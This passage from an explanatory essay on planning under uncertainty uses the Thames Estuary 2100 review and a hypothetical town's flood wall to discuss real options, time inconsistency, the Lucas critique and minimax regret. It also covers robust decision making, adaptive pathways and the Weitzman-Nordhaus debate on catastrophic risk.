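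The first full review changed the timetable. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, officials now want to upgrade the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050 instead of 2065, and to choose the barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, to allow more time for planning and approval. They would therefore have ten fewer years of sea-level measurements when they choose. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion. The estimate had risen by around half since 2012 because of inflation, defences wearing out faster than expected and a better understanding of the existing system.

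The review also found that the costs and benefits of all the options had moved much closer together, and officials decided to keep every option open. Learning more about the options is most valuable when their expected net benefits are close. If the difference in net benefit between two barriers follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of £1 billion, then finding out which is better before choosing is worth about £400 million on average. If the curve were instead centred on £3 billion, finding out would be worth almost nothing.

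The Thames plan is good evidence that a government can write a contingent plan and then change it when the facts change. It isn't yet evidence that this approach is cheaper, because the expensive decisions are still to come, but model studies suggest that it could be. Woodward, Gouldby and Kapelan applied real options to flood defences at Thamesmead, on the estuary, and found the potential for substantial savings compared with the traditional, precautionary approach. An earlier study of a small section of the estuary, *Incorporating real options into flood risk management decision making*, had similar preliminary results.

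### What officials are told to do with real options

British flood policy has promoted adjustable schemes since the 2000s, yet engineers have mostly gone on building for an assumed future. *Accounting for adaptive capacity in FCERM options appraisal* (Brisley, Cooper and colleagues, 2018), a study of flood and coastal defence for the Environment Agency, identified the lack of clear methods for valuing flexibility as one of the reasons and recommended decision trees. In one of the accompanying case studies, a town can let people build homes on land beside a river, which leaves room only for a narrow wall that would be very expensive to raise, or it can buy the land and keep it empty so that a future defence will cost less. The empty land has value because of what the town can still do with it.

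The UK government's 2026 handbook suggests decision trees for sequential decisions and for those that are irreversible or very expensive to reverse. It describes real options analysis as a way to find out whether a design can include flexibility to use later, as new information emerges. It recommends this method for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse after the initial investment, but warns that the method usually needs probabilities for the different scenarios, which can introduce "spurious accuracy".

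The warning is fair, but it applies to more than real options. The figure of 56 for the high wall depends on the same probability, 0.4, as the figure of 72 for the raisable wall. But a decision tree also needs guesses about what people will have learned by each date and how reliable that information will be, and these are often harder to defend than a forecast of the hazard.

An analyst can avoid false precision by reporting switching values along with the total. If p is the probability that the town's hazard is high, the expected net benefits are 240p − 40 for the high wall, 60p + 10 for the low wall and 180p for the raisable one. The raisable wall is the best choice whenever p is between about 8% and 67%. Councillors who would never agree on 40% may well agree that the true figure lies in that range, which is enough to choose the raisable wall.

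The cost of raising the wall has a similar margin. It could rise from 60 to 100, the cost of a complete high wall today, before building the high wall now became the better plan. The figure of 72 also depends on the town raising the wall if the hazard proves high, and this assumption has the least room for error. If there is more than a one in three chance that a future council won't raise the wall, the town should build the high wall now.

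## Why long chains of decisions defeat the analysis

The town's decision tree has one later decision, and the news before it can take only two forms. Longer chains are harder to analyse, partly because the number of calculations grows quickly and partly because people, including the town's future councillors, respond to a plan in ways that a tree leaves out.

### Counting the branches

A plan with ten stages, each with three possible actions followed by three possible outcomes, has 9¹⁰ paths through its decision tree, or about 3.5 billion, because each stage multiplies the number of paths by nine. A computer can add up that many numbers in seconds, but someone has to build a model that gives a believable value for each path. With twenty stages, there would be about 12 billion billion paths.

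The number of contingent plans grows much faster, because a contingent plan names an action for every possible series of outcomes. With one stage there are 3 plans. With two stages, a plan consists of a first action and a one-stage plan for each of the three outcomes, so there are 3 × 3³ = 81 plans. With three stages there are 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323, and with four there are as many plans as there are paths in the twenty-stage tree. The counting rule comes from Kaelbling et al. (1998), a paper on planning by machines that can't fully observe their surroundings.

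Working backwards avoids listing the plans, and it takes even less work if many paths lead to the same position. If the ten-stage problem has only 100 possible positions at each stage, the analyst needs to make 1,000 choices. But the number of positions also multiplies with each indicator the analyst has to track. Officials on the Thames watch ten indicators. If each could take five values, there would be about 9.8 million positions, and an eleventh indicator would multiply that by five. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality.

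Analysts of long plans therefore take shortcuts. The safest is to drop any plan that is worse than another whatever the probabilities are. The town's low wall has an expected net benefit of 60p + 10, which is above zero for every p, so the town can drop "no wall". Most pruning is rougher. An analyst who drops branches because they are unlikely will drop the rare disasters, and a 1% chance of 5,000 in damage is an expected loss equal to the cost of the low wall.

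Another shortcut is to sample some of the possible futures and find the best plan for those. According to *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (2019), a three-stage problem generally needs a number of sampled futures proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error the analyst will tolerate. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples. Each further stage multiplies that factor by four, so with ten stages, halving the error takes about 262,000 times as many. *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) reports that some cleverer methods can handle many stages if a few numbers can describe the position, while others can handle many variables but only a few stages. A sixty-year plan for a whole estuary has many stages and many variables.

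The analyst can also fix a rule for the later choices, or let a computer learn one by trial and error. Kaelbling et al. give an example where this works perfectly. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward's door gains 10, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 and gives the correct side 85% of the time. For someone who starts with no idea where the tiger is, the whole decision tree reduces to the rule of listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other.

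But the rule is only right for those numbers. If listening is 65% accurate, the best rule waits for a lead of five. Someone who still opened a door at a lead of two would be right about 78% of the time and lose about 15 on average. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) points out another weakness of learned rules, which is that the standard methods don't naturally enforce hard limits, such as a fixed budget or the fact that you can't build half a barrier. Scenario trees can include such limits, but they grow too fast.

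### Ten steps at 90%

If a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed, and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). If each step has an 80% chance, the plan has about an 11% chance. Few experts could say with confidence whether a step's chance is 80% or 90%, yet the difference can decide whether the plan is worth carrying out. If the plan costs 20 and brings 100 only when all ten steps succeed, its expected net benefit is about +15 at 90% per step and −9 at 80%.

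People may also inflate these probabilities without noticing. The blog post *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope* describes a planning exercise in which people said their plan was impossible unless some assumption held, admitted they wouldn't normally think it likely, and then gave it about 70%. This is an anecdote about a handful of people, but the effect on a long plan would be large. A plan that depends on five independent steps has a 17% chance of success if each step has a 70% chance, but a 1% chance if each has a 40% chance.

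Multiplying probabilities can also make a plan look less likely to succeed than it is. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, needed from officials and organisations. Even if each agreement were 99% likely, the chance of getting all 70 would be only about half, which makes it hard to explain how governments get anything done. Alexander (1989) replied in *Improbable Implementation* that the result depends on the model's assumptions, that nobody had evidence for the probabilities, and that the model fits only one special kind of programme.

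Officials who are refused can usually try again. Two independent tries at each step raise an 80% chance of success to 96%, and a plan with ten such steps then succeeds 66% of the time. The steps can also share a cause. Once a powerful minister backs the plan, for example, most of the agreements follow.

Being able to stop early helps too. Suppose the plan's cost of 20 is 2 for each step, and officials stop as soon as a step fails. If each step has an 80% chance of success, they spend only about 9 on average, and the expected net benefit rises from −9 to about +2. A long chain therefore does the most harm to a plan that commits all its money at the start.

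### What the later council will do

Let q be the probability that the council of year 10 really does raise the wall if the hazard proves high. The raisable wall is then worth

0.4 × (60 + 120q) = 24 + 48q

which is why q has to be above two thirds for the raisable wall to beat the high one. A council that expects its successors to be short of money, or to be facing an election, might reasonably put q at one half, and should then build the high wall. Guaranteeing the work would raise the best available figure from 56 to 72, so the town could pay up to 16 for a guarantee, such as a reserve fund that later councils can't spend on anything else. The guarantee has to depend on the hazard, though. A contract to raise the wall in year 10 whatever happens would bring the plan's value down to 36.

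A later council that left the wall too low would be making a mistake. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a harder problem, in which later officials make no mistake and share the original planners' aims. Suppose it is best for society if nobody builds on a certain flood plain, but any houses built there would be worth protecting. People would stay away if they were sure the government would never protect the plain. But they know that once the houses are up, the government will find a levee worth its cost, so they build the houses and the government builds the levee.

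Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan at the start (never protect the plain) stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Write S for society's welfare, g for the later policy and h for what the public does earlier because it expects g. The full effect of a small change in the policy is

dS/dg = ∂S/∂g + (∂S/∂h) × (dh/dg)

By the time the later government chooses, the houses are built and h can't change, so it considers only the first term. The best plan depends on both terms. Working back from the end of a decision tree also leaves out the second term, because the analyst settles the last decision first, as if nobody had anticipated it.

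*Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria* (King, 2006) models the flood plain as a small game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone has an income of 100 and enjoys living on the plain as much as an extra 5 of income. A dam would cost each person 20 in tax, wherever they live. Without a dam, floods cut the income of anyone on the plain to 60.

| | No dam | Dam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live elsewhere | 100 | 80 |
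| Live on the plain | 65 | 85 |

If the government can bind itself never to build the dam, everyone lives elsewhere and has 100. If it waits to see where people live, that outcome is still possible, but so is a worse one. If everyone expects everyone else to move to the plain, they will also expect the government to build the dam, because the plain's residents will have 85 with it and 65 without it. One person can't prevent this by staying away, and would still pay the tax and end up with 80. So they all move in and have 85, which is 15 less than they could have had. Once they have moved in, a cost-benefit analysis of the dam would correctly show a net benefit of 20 a head.

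King's remedy, like Kydland and Prescott's, is a law against building on the plain, which everyone in the game would vote for in advance. Charging the whole cost of the dam to the people it protects would also work, as long as the government stuck to it, because living on the plain would then yield 85, compared with 100 elsewhere. A rule that binds later governments can still take account of new information. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set out in advance how to respond to different circumstances, which makes it a contingent plan that officials may not rewrite.

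Jakarta may be a real example of this game. The city floods often, and the government has proposed a sea wall. In *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, Hsiao (2023) modelled developers and residents who take flood risk into account, and found that government protection keeps them on the coast, with little movement inland even in the long run. Incentives to move inland reduce the problem. These results depend on how well the model describes what people in Jakarta expect their government to do.

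### When the forecast depends on the plan

Forecasters usually estimate how people behave from past records and then ask what would happen under a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this can fail even if the records are perfect. A forecasting model has the form

next position = F(current position, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for people's habits, such as the share of income they spend. But people form those habits partly in response to the policy they expect, so θ changes when the policy does.

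Suppose households spend 90% of their after-tax income, and the government takes an extra 10 from an after-tax income of 100 for one year. A model that assumes the 90% stays fixed predicts that spending will fall from 90 to 81. But households that know the tax is temporary will draw on their savings and hardly cut back, so the share they spend rises to nearly 100%. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

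Flood defences change behaviour too. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new American levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50% compared with areas without levee protection, an effect that faded but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, which describes a study of thousands of levee systems, also reports faster urban growth behind levees than around them.

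This matters for the town's low wall, which leaves damage of 180 if the hazard is high. If the wall eventually led people to put 50% more property on the riverside, that damage would rise to 270, and the wall's expected net benefit would fall by 0.4 × 90 = 36, from 34 to −2. This is a real loss to society if the newcomers don't know the danger or expect taxpayers to cover their losses. If they know the danger and pay for their own losses, they presumably gain at least as much as they lose by living by the river, and the analyst should count that gain.

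A levee can also push water onto neighbouring land. Bradt and Aldy (2023) use house prices to estimate that levees built by the US Army Corps of Engineers since 1990 are worth $862 million to the owners of protected homes, but that the extra flood risk costs other owners $631 million. *Flood Your Neighbors* finds that after floods, farming declined most in counties that had no levees but lay next to counties that did.

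The neighbours may then build levees of their own. Suppose two towns face each other across a river. A levee costs either town 40, saves it 60 in damage and pushes 45 of damage onto the other. Each town gains 20 by building, whatever the other does, so its own cost-benefit analysis would recommend the levee. But if both build, each pays 40, saves 60 and suffers 45, ending up 25 worse off than if neither had built. The best plan for both is an agreement not to build, but a decision tree that treats the other town's levee as a chance event with a fixed probability cannot include such an agreement.

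An analyst can include some reactions. Bellman's rule lets the probabilities depend on the town's action, so if building a levee makes the other town more likely to build one, the analyst can enter a higher probability. This makes the problem larger. *A Node Formulation for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2021) solved all its test problems of this kind, some of which took about five hours, but reports that more than a handful of stages may soon be too many. The rule still leaves out reactions to decisions that the town hasn't made yet, such as people building on a flood plain because they expect a levee.

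Lucas concluded that analysts should compare announced rules, because people's responses are predictable only if they understand the policy. That is good advice, but it requires evidence on how people behaved under similar rules, and there won't be any for a new kind of plan.

### Branches that nobody drew

A decision tree contains only the actions and events that someone thought of. If nobody had suggested a raisable wall, the appraisal would not have shown that the town was missing its best plan.

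The longer the plan, the more likely it is that something will happen that isn't on the decision tree. If the chance is 10% at each stage, a ten-stage plan has a 65% chance of at least one such event. In 1793 Parliament approved the Grand Junction Canal between London and the Midlands. A sixty-year appraisal would have run to 1853, but a railway between London and Birmingham opened in 1838, and nobody in 1793 could have given it a probability. An analyst can add a branch called "something else", but can't say what the town should do on it or what it would be worth. Such surprises tend to favour plans that leave money and land free, because a new option is worth more to a town that can still take it up.

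Some plans aim to change the conditions their forecasts depend on. People consulted for HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* said that the British method works for marginal changes but less well for "transformational" ones, which come from major investment in an area. The Treasury agreed that transformational changes are generally more uncertain.

A bypass that saves each driver ten minutes is a marginal change, because the drivers already use the road and can be counted. A railway meant to revive a declining town depends on people who haven't moved there yet, and each firm's decision to move depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose the line costs 300 and brings benefits of 500 if the town revives and 100 if it doesn't. The expected benefits equal the cost if the town has a 50% chance of reviving. The record of ordinary railways is a poor guide to that chance, and the government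 can change it by committing to the housing and colleges that would make the town attractive. British government actuaries make a similar point about cutting carbon emissions, where the benefits depend on how households and businesses respond, and those responses may invalidate the assumptions behind the first forecast.

Promoters have a reason to call a weak project transformational. One check is to ask where the growth comes from. If 700 of the 1,000 jobs in the revived town moved from the next town, the country has gained only 300.

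The Treasury is testing, in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth, a way to appraise all the projects in a place together. This should capture the benefits that a railway and new homes bring only in combination. In June 2026, the Treasury was still promising further guidance on transformational change. The lower discount rate, which came out of the same review, doesn't make distant benefits more likely to occur.

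### Looking only a few steps ahead

An analyst could reply that the town doesn't need the whole tree, because it only has to choose its next step. It can look a few steps ahead, put a rough value on the position it would then be in, and appraise again when it gets there, much as a chess program searches some moves ahead and scores the resulting position.

Estimating the value of a distant position, instead of planning beyond it, often works. Discounting reduces the effect of distant errors. At 3% a year, an error of 100 in the value of a position 30 years away changes today's figure by only 41. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect the ranking. In a version of the tiger problem with discounting, Kaelbling et al. found that looking more than 56 steps ahead no longer changed the structure of the best plan.

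For the town, the rough value doesn't have to be very accurate. If the hazard proves high, owning a raisable wall in year 10 is worth 240, the 300 of damage it can prevent minus the 60 it costs to raise. The high wall would be the better choice only if that estimate were more than 40 too high. But the rough value has to include the option of raising the wall, or the town will reject its best plan.

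Re-appraisal can't fix a first step that the town can't undo, such as building on the marsh. It also helps little when results come late. If a barrier takes 20 years to plan and build, officials have no evidence of how well it performs until they have spent the money.

The analysis also fails when people anticipate it. The later government in Kydland and Prescott's example isn't short-sighted, and it fairly values the position that each choice leads to. The outcome is still worse than under a rule, because people on the flood plain are counting on the government to look at the case afresh. Lucas called the hope that policies change behaviour only slowly "both false and misleading". A temporary tax changes behaviour at once. Where the change is slow, the harm still counts, though short-term appraisals usually leave it out.

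Repeated appraisal can also lead planners to finish a bad project. Suppose a promoter says that a tramway will cost 100 and bring benefits of 110. After spending 60, the town learns that finishing will cost another 100. The 60 is already spent, so finishing brings a net gain of 110 − 100 = 10, and the town rightly carries on. In total it pays 160 for benefits of 110, although only the first appraisal was wrong.

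## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

Every expected value calculated so far for the town's walls uses a probability of 0.4 that the flood hazard is high. Suppose two engineers dispute that figure, one estimating 15% from a century of river records and the other 60% from climate models. Averaging their estimates would give a probability that neither engineer believes.

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people know the chances as they do with dice, from uncertainty, where they don't. Economists now often use "ambiguity" for cases in which people cannot agree on or defend a single set of probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat such cases differently from those with known odds. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people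 would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in either bet. People seem to avoid odds they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

### How far apart people can be and still agree

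The town may be able to choose a wall without settling the engineers' disagreement. By the formulas given earlier, the raisable wall is best whenever p, the probability of a high hazard, is between about 8% and 67%. These limits are called switching probabilities. Both engineers' estimates of p lie between them, so both should recommend the raisable wall, although one expects it to bring 27 and the other 108.

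The engineers agree only because the town can build the raisable wall. If its only options were the low and high walls, the switching probability would be 28% and they would disagree.

The range also shrinks if other inputs are in doubt. If there is only an 80% chance that a later council would raise the wall when it should, the raisable wall is best for p between about 10% and 48%, and the engineer who says 60% would want the high wall. An ordinary switching value varies one input at a time, so it can make a plan look safer than it is. If only p or only the chance that the council acts changes, the raisable wall stays ahead until p rises above 67% or that chance falls below 67%. But if p is 50% and the chance that the council acts is 75%, the high wall is already ahead, by 80 to 75.

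Choosing the wrong plan near a switching probability does little harm, because the plans are almost equally good there. Someone who puts p at 80% should prefer the high wall, but would lose only 8 on average by choosing the raisable one.

### Rules that use no probabilities

The UK government tells officials to consider at least two climate scenarios, with 2°C and 4°C of warming, for proposals that run to 2040 or later. Officials who have results for each scenario but no agreed probabilities might want a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities.

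Under the maximin rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, the town chooses the plan whose worst outcome is best. Under minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the town works out, for each possible future, how much worse each plan would be than the best plan for that future. This shortfall is the plan's regret in that future, and the town chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

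| Plan | Net benefit, high hazard | Net benefit, low hazard | Largest regret | Final wealth, high hazard | Final wealth, low hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wall | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 440 |
| Low wall | 70 | 10 | 130 | 270 | 450 |
| High wall | 200 | −40 | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| Raisable wall | 180 | 0 | 20 | 380 | 440 |

The town would choose the raisable wall under minimax regret. That wall does 20 worse than the high wall if the hazard is high and 10 worse than the low wall if the hazard is low.

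Under maximin, an analyst could change the recommendation by comparing the plans on wealth instead of net benefit. The low wall has the best worst-case net benefit, 10, but the high wall has the best worst-case wealth, 400. Net benefit is wealth minus the baseline, which is 200 under the high hazard and 440 under the low one. Adding the baseline back moves the low wall's worst case from the low hazard to the high one, and leaves the high wall with 400 under either. Expected values rank the plans the same way on both measures, because adding the baseline back raises every plan's average by 344. Defenders of maximin can fairly reply that a cautious town should care about how poor it might end up, and so should use wealth.

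Even when maximin is applied to wealth, one remote possibility can still determine the choice. As mentioned earlier, the ground under the town might be so porous that any wall is useless. In that case, with a high hazard, the town ends up with 200 if it has built nothing and less if it has built any wall. A council following maximin would therefore build nothing, even if the chance of porous ground were one in a billion. The rule makes more sense against an opponent who looks for the weakest point, such as an enemy choosing where to attack.

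Regret depends on which plans are on the list, though not on the baseline, since adding the same amount to every plan in a given future leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Suppose someone proposes a barrage that costs 210, stops all flooding and has turbines that earn 170 if the river runs high. Its net benefit is 260 with a high hazard and −150 with a low one. The largest regrets are now 160 for the barrage, 80 for the raisable wall and 60 for the high wall, so the town switches from the raisable wall to the high one because of a barrage it isn't going to build. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this kind of objection in 1954. One reply is that voters will judge councillors by the opportunities they turned down, but although that may explain what councillors do, it is a poor reason to build a different wall.

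A compromise is to use a range of probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a person who makes choices like those in Ellsberg's urn can be described as judging each plan by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. If p could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the lowest expected net benefits are 36 for the raisable wall, 22 for the low wall and 8 for the high wall. But if the range runs from 5% to 75%, the problem with maximin returns, because the low wall is best on net benefit and the high wall is best on wealth.

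*Probability Bound Analysis* (Iskandar, 2021) gives formulas for calculating the range of probabilities from whatever summary figures are available, without assuming a particular shape of distribution. Suppose the hazard counts as high if the worst flood exceeds 4 metres, and the town knows only that this flood will be between 0 and 6 metres, with an average of 2. The probability of a high hazard is then at most 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, which is enough to rule out the high wall. If the standard deviation is known to be 1 metre, the limit falls to 20%. The town still can't decide between the low wall and the raisable one, because the range includes 8%. Iskandar's method also assumes that uncertain inputs are independent of each other, which is a strong assumption when little is known about them.

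### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for what they call deep uncertainty. This includes disagreement about probabilities, but also about which model is right or how to value the outcomes. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail:

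1. With the people involved, they settle the candidate plans, the goals and the uncertainties.
2. They run each plan through a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without saying how likely each combination is.
3. They search the results for a simple description of the cases in which a plan does badly, such as "fast sea-level rise and a long-lived building". This step is called scenario discovery.
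4. They compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, change the plans to deal with the failures, and run them again.

Coverage and density measure how well a description identifies the futures in which a plan fails. Coverage is the share of all failures that the description captures, and density is the share of the futures it fits that are failures. If a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a description fits 180 futures of which 150 are failures, the description has 75% coverage (150 of 200) and 83% density (150 of 180).

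*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles. The edges of the port's twenty container terminals are about 3.7 metres above average sea level, and the high-voltage cables underneath are at 2.8 metres. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 if emissions stay high, with roughly a one in three chance of a rise outside that range. A rise of 0.98 metres would leave about 1.8 metres between the average sea level and the cables to cover tides and storms.

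The researchers examined whether the port should strengthen a terminal against extreme floods at its next upgrade. They gave ordinary probability distributions to the inputs they understood well and varied the others without probabilities. They then identified the conditions in which strengthening would pass a cost-benefit test, and how likely those conditions would have to be to justify it. They brought in the disputed sea-level projections only after that. With invented numbers, if strengthening costs $2 million and would save $40 million under those conditions and nothing otherwise, the conditions need a probability of at least 5%. Managers can then ask whether 5% is plausible given the science, which is easier than agreeing on a whole distribution for the sea level in 2100.

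Sriver and colleagues also did a full probabilistic analysis, which led to similar recommendations. The robust method therefore changed the information the port received and the order of the argument more than it changed the decision. But Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, cite a 2013 study by Matrosov and colleagues in which robust decision making and a British water-industry method of economic optimisation gave quite different results. None of these comparisons can show which method led to better decisions, because that would take decades of outcomes.

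Kwakkel and colleagues also tried robust decision making on an imaginary Dutch river. They found that the method gives no guidance on many of the choices analysts have to make, and that the outcome depends on the order in which they explore the problem. People can also mistake success in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures for a 90% chance of success. That share depends on which futures the analyst chose to simulate, so adding more with fast sea-level rise would lower it even if such a rise were no more likely.

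Sriver and colleagues argue that it is safer to treat a well-understood uncertainty as deep than to treat a deep uncertainty as well understood, since the first mistake mainly adds computing. But an analyst who sets aside good evidence about probabilities may also lead the town to choose expensive protection against something very unlikely.

### Changing course on a signal

When robust decision making finds a weakness, the planner still has to decide what to do about it. One answer is to plan a change of course. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using water management in the Rhine Delta as the example:

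1. Set targets, such as a maximum number of days a year on which ships can't use a river.
2. For the current policy and each possible action, find the conditions under which it would stop meeting the targets. This is its tipping point.
3. Use several climate and economic scenarios to estimate when each tipping point might arrive.
4. Draw a map of the routes from one action to the next, leaving out impossible or wasteful ones.
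5. Compare the routes, choose what to do now, and list what must be done to keep the later options open.
6. Choose what to monitor and what reading will trigger the next action.

In an example map from Kwakkel and colleagues, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Actions A and D would each meet the targets for the next hundred years in every climate scenario. Action B would meet them for only about five more years. Action C would meet them for the full hundred years except in the high-end scenarios, where planners would have to switch to A or D or combine C with B. Planners can draw this map without probabilities. The town's raisable wall is a very short pathway, since the plan is to raise it if the hazard proves high.

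A trigger is hard to set when the speed of the river's rise is uncertain. Suppose a wall can cope with another 50 centimetres of river rise and takes eight years to raise. If the river rises by 5 centimetres a year, work has to start after a rise of only 10 centimetres. If the town always starts at 10 centimetres and the river rises by 2 centimetres a year, the higher wall will be ready twelve years early. At a 3% discount rate, delaying the work by those twelve years would have cut the present value of its cost by about 30%. A better trigger uses the speed as well as the level, so that work starts at 34 centimetres if the river is rising by 2 centimetres a year. But the town then needs enough years of measurements to tell the two speeds apart.

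The targets also partly replace the prices used in cost-benefit analysis. A policy reaches its tipping point when it misses its target, whether meeting that target is worth £1 million or £1 billion. Planners may therefore replace a defence that was still good value, or keep one long after a better defence would have been worth its cost. Kwakkel and colleagues concluded that robust decision making and pathways complement each other, since robust decision making finds the weaknesses and pathways offer a way to handle them. Cost-benefit analysis is still useful for choosing between the finished pathways, although it brings back the disputed probabilities.

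Analysts use the same kind of search outside water planning. In *Simulation-based decision support for evaluating operational plans* (2015), Schubert, Moradi and colleagues tested versions of a military plan with 43 actions to find the limits beyond which it risked drastic failure.

### When the worst case dominates the average

In all these examples the possible loss has a limit. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens to cost-benefit analysis when it doesn't. He proved that under certain assumptions the expected value of an extra pound in the future is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

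Suppose C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, and an extra pound is worth C^(−η) to people in the future, where η is relative risk aversion. If y is the logarithm of C, this value equals e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. The average value of an extra pound therefore depends on how quickly the probability of very low values shrinks as y falls.

If y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the probability shrinks faster than e^(−ηy) grows, so the average is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from past observations, and the true spread may be larger than the estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which is almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. Its tail probabilities shrink only like 1 ÷ |y|ᵐ, where m grows with the number of observations. Since e^(−ηy) eventually outgrows any power of |y|, the average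 is infinite for any finite amount of data.

This infinity comes from futures with almost no consumption at all, and Weitzman knew that analysts could remove it by setting a minimum. His point was that the answer then depends on the minimum they choose. He tied it to a number λ, the rate at which society would give up consumption to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With η = 2, his formulas imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

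λq ÷ (1 + λq)

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, this is 33% if λ is 100, Weitzman's rough figure for how individuals value their own lives. It is 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. Nobody knows what λ should be for a civilisation.

Weitzman's main example was the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of greenhouse gases. Using 22 studies and a rough allowance for carbon released by thawing soils, he put the chance of more than 10°C at about 5%, and called such numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Research has since narrowed the range, and in 2021 the IPCC put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, excluding such slow releases, at between 2°C and 5°C with 90% confidence.

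William Nordhaus, whose models Weitzman was criticising, first argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) developed several objections, including that the utility function is unrealistic when consumption is near zero. The function implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision, and no society behaves like that.

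Another objection is that history doesn't show tails fat enough to make the average value of an extra pound infinite. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found falls of more than half in 1.1% of cases. If the chance that consumption drops below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^κ for small c, the average is finite when η is below κ. Nordhaus's estimates of κ run from about 2.3 for the worst collapses to about 4.5. He puts the limit on η at κ + 1, but that is correct only if κ is the exponent of the probability density, and he estimated the exponent of the cumulative distribution. So with η = 2 the average is finite on all his estimates, though with less room than he suggests, and with η = 3 it is infinite on the lowest ones. National collapses since 1950 are also an imperfect guide to a global one,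 because the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem doesn't include policies. A cost-benefit analysis needs only the difference between plans, which can be finite even if the expected utility of each plan is minus infinity. For example, if no available plan would stop the worst asteroids, they affect every plan equally and don't change the comparison. The objection is weaker for climate change, because cutting emissions changes the chance of the worst outcomes.

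Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had answered the earlier version by moving away from the theorem's mathematics. He argued that standard climate models extend damage estimates for small amounts of warming to extreme warming with little justification. A common formula fitted to a 2% loss of consumption at 3°C implies a loss of only 18% at 10°C. Weitzman's exponential alternative gives about 20%, so changing the formula alone doesn't make 10°C a catastrophe. Someone has to judge whether a world that hot would be somewhat poorer or barely habitable, and neither economist had data on that.

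Weitzman's and Nordhaus's arguments lead to compatible advice about reporting an expected net benefit. Weitzman puts the burden of proof on analysts who leave out the extreme cases. Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events included, to see whether the best policy stops changing. If each tenfold rarer flood does five times as much damage, each step adds half as much expected damage as the one before, and the total soon levels off. If each does twelve times as much, every step adds more than the last, and the total depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. In that case, the analyst should report how the plans' ranking changes with the cutoff, because a single expected value would depend mostly on that choice.

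The town can safely report its figure of 72 for the raisable wall because the flood damage can't exceed 300, which is less than the 500 the town has. The UK government warns that ordinary ranges often miss rare extreme outcomes, such as pandemics, but that warning applies to plans with much more at stake.

### Is there always a best guess?

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think the town already has what it needs for an ordinary expected-value calculation. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had definite probabilities and maximised expected utility. A council that declines to name a probability still has to build something. If it cares only about expected net benefit and chooses the high wall over the raisable one, it is acting as if p were above 67%.

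Being unsure about the probability doesn't by itself change the calculation. If the council thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, each wall has the same expected net benefit as it would at 40%, because that benefit is linear in p. Where ignorance should make people more cautious, as with the possible size of a catastrophe, Weitzman thought that expected utility might already capture the extra caution without a separate allowance for ambiguity aversion.

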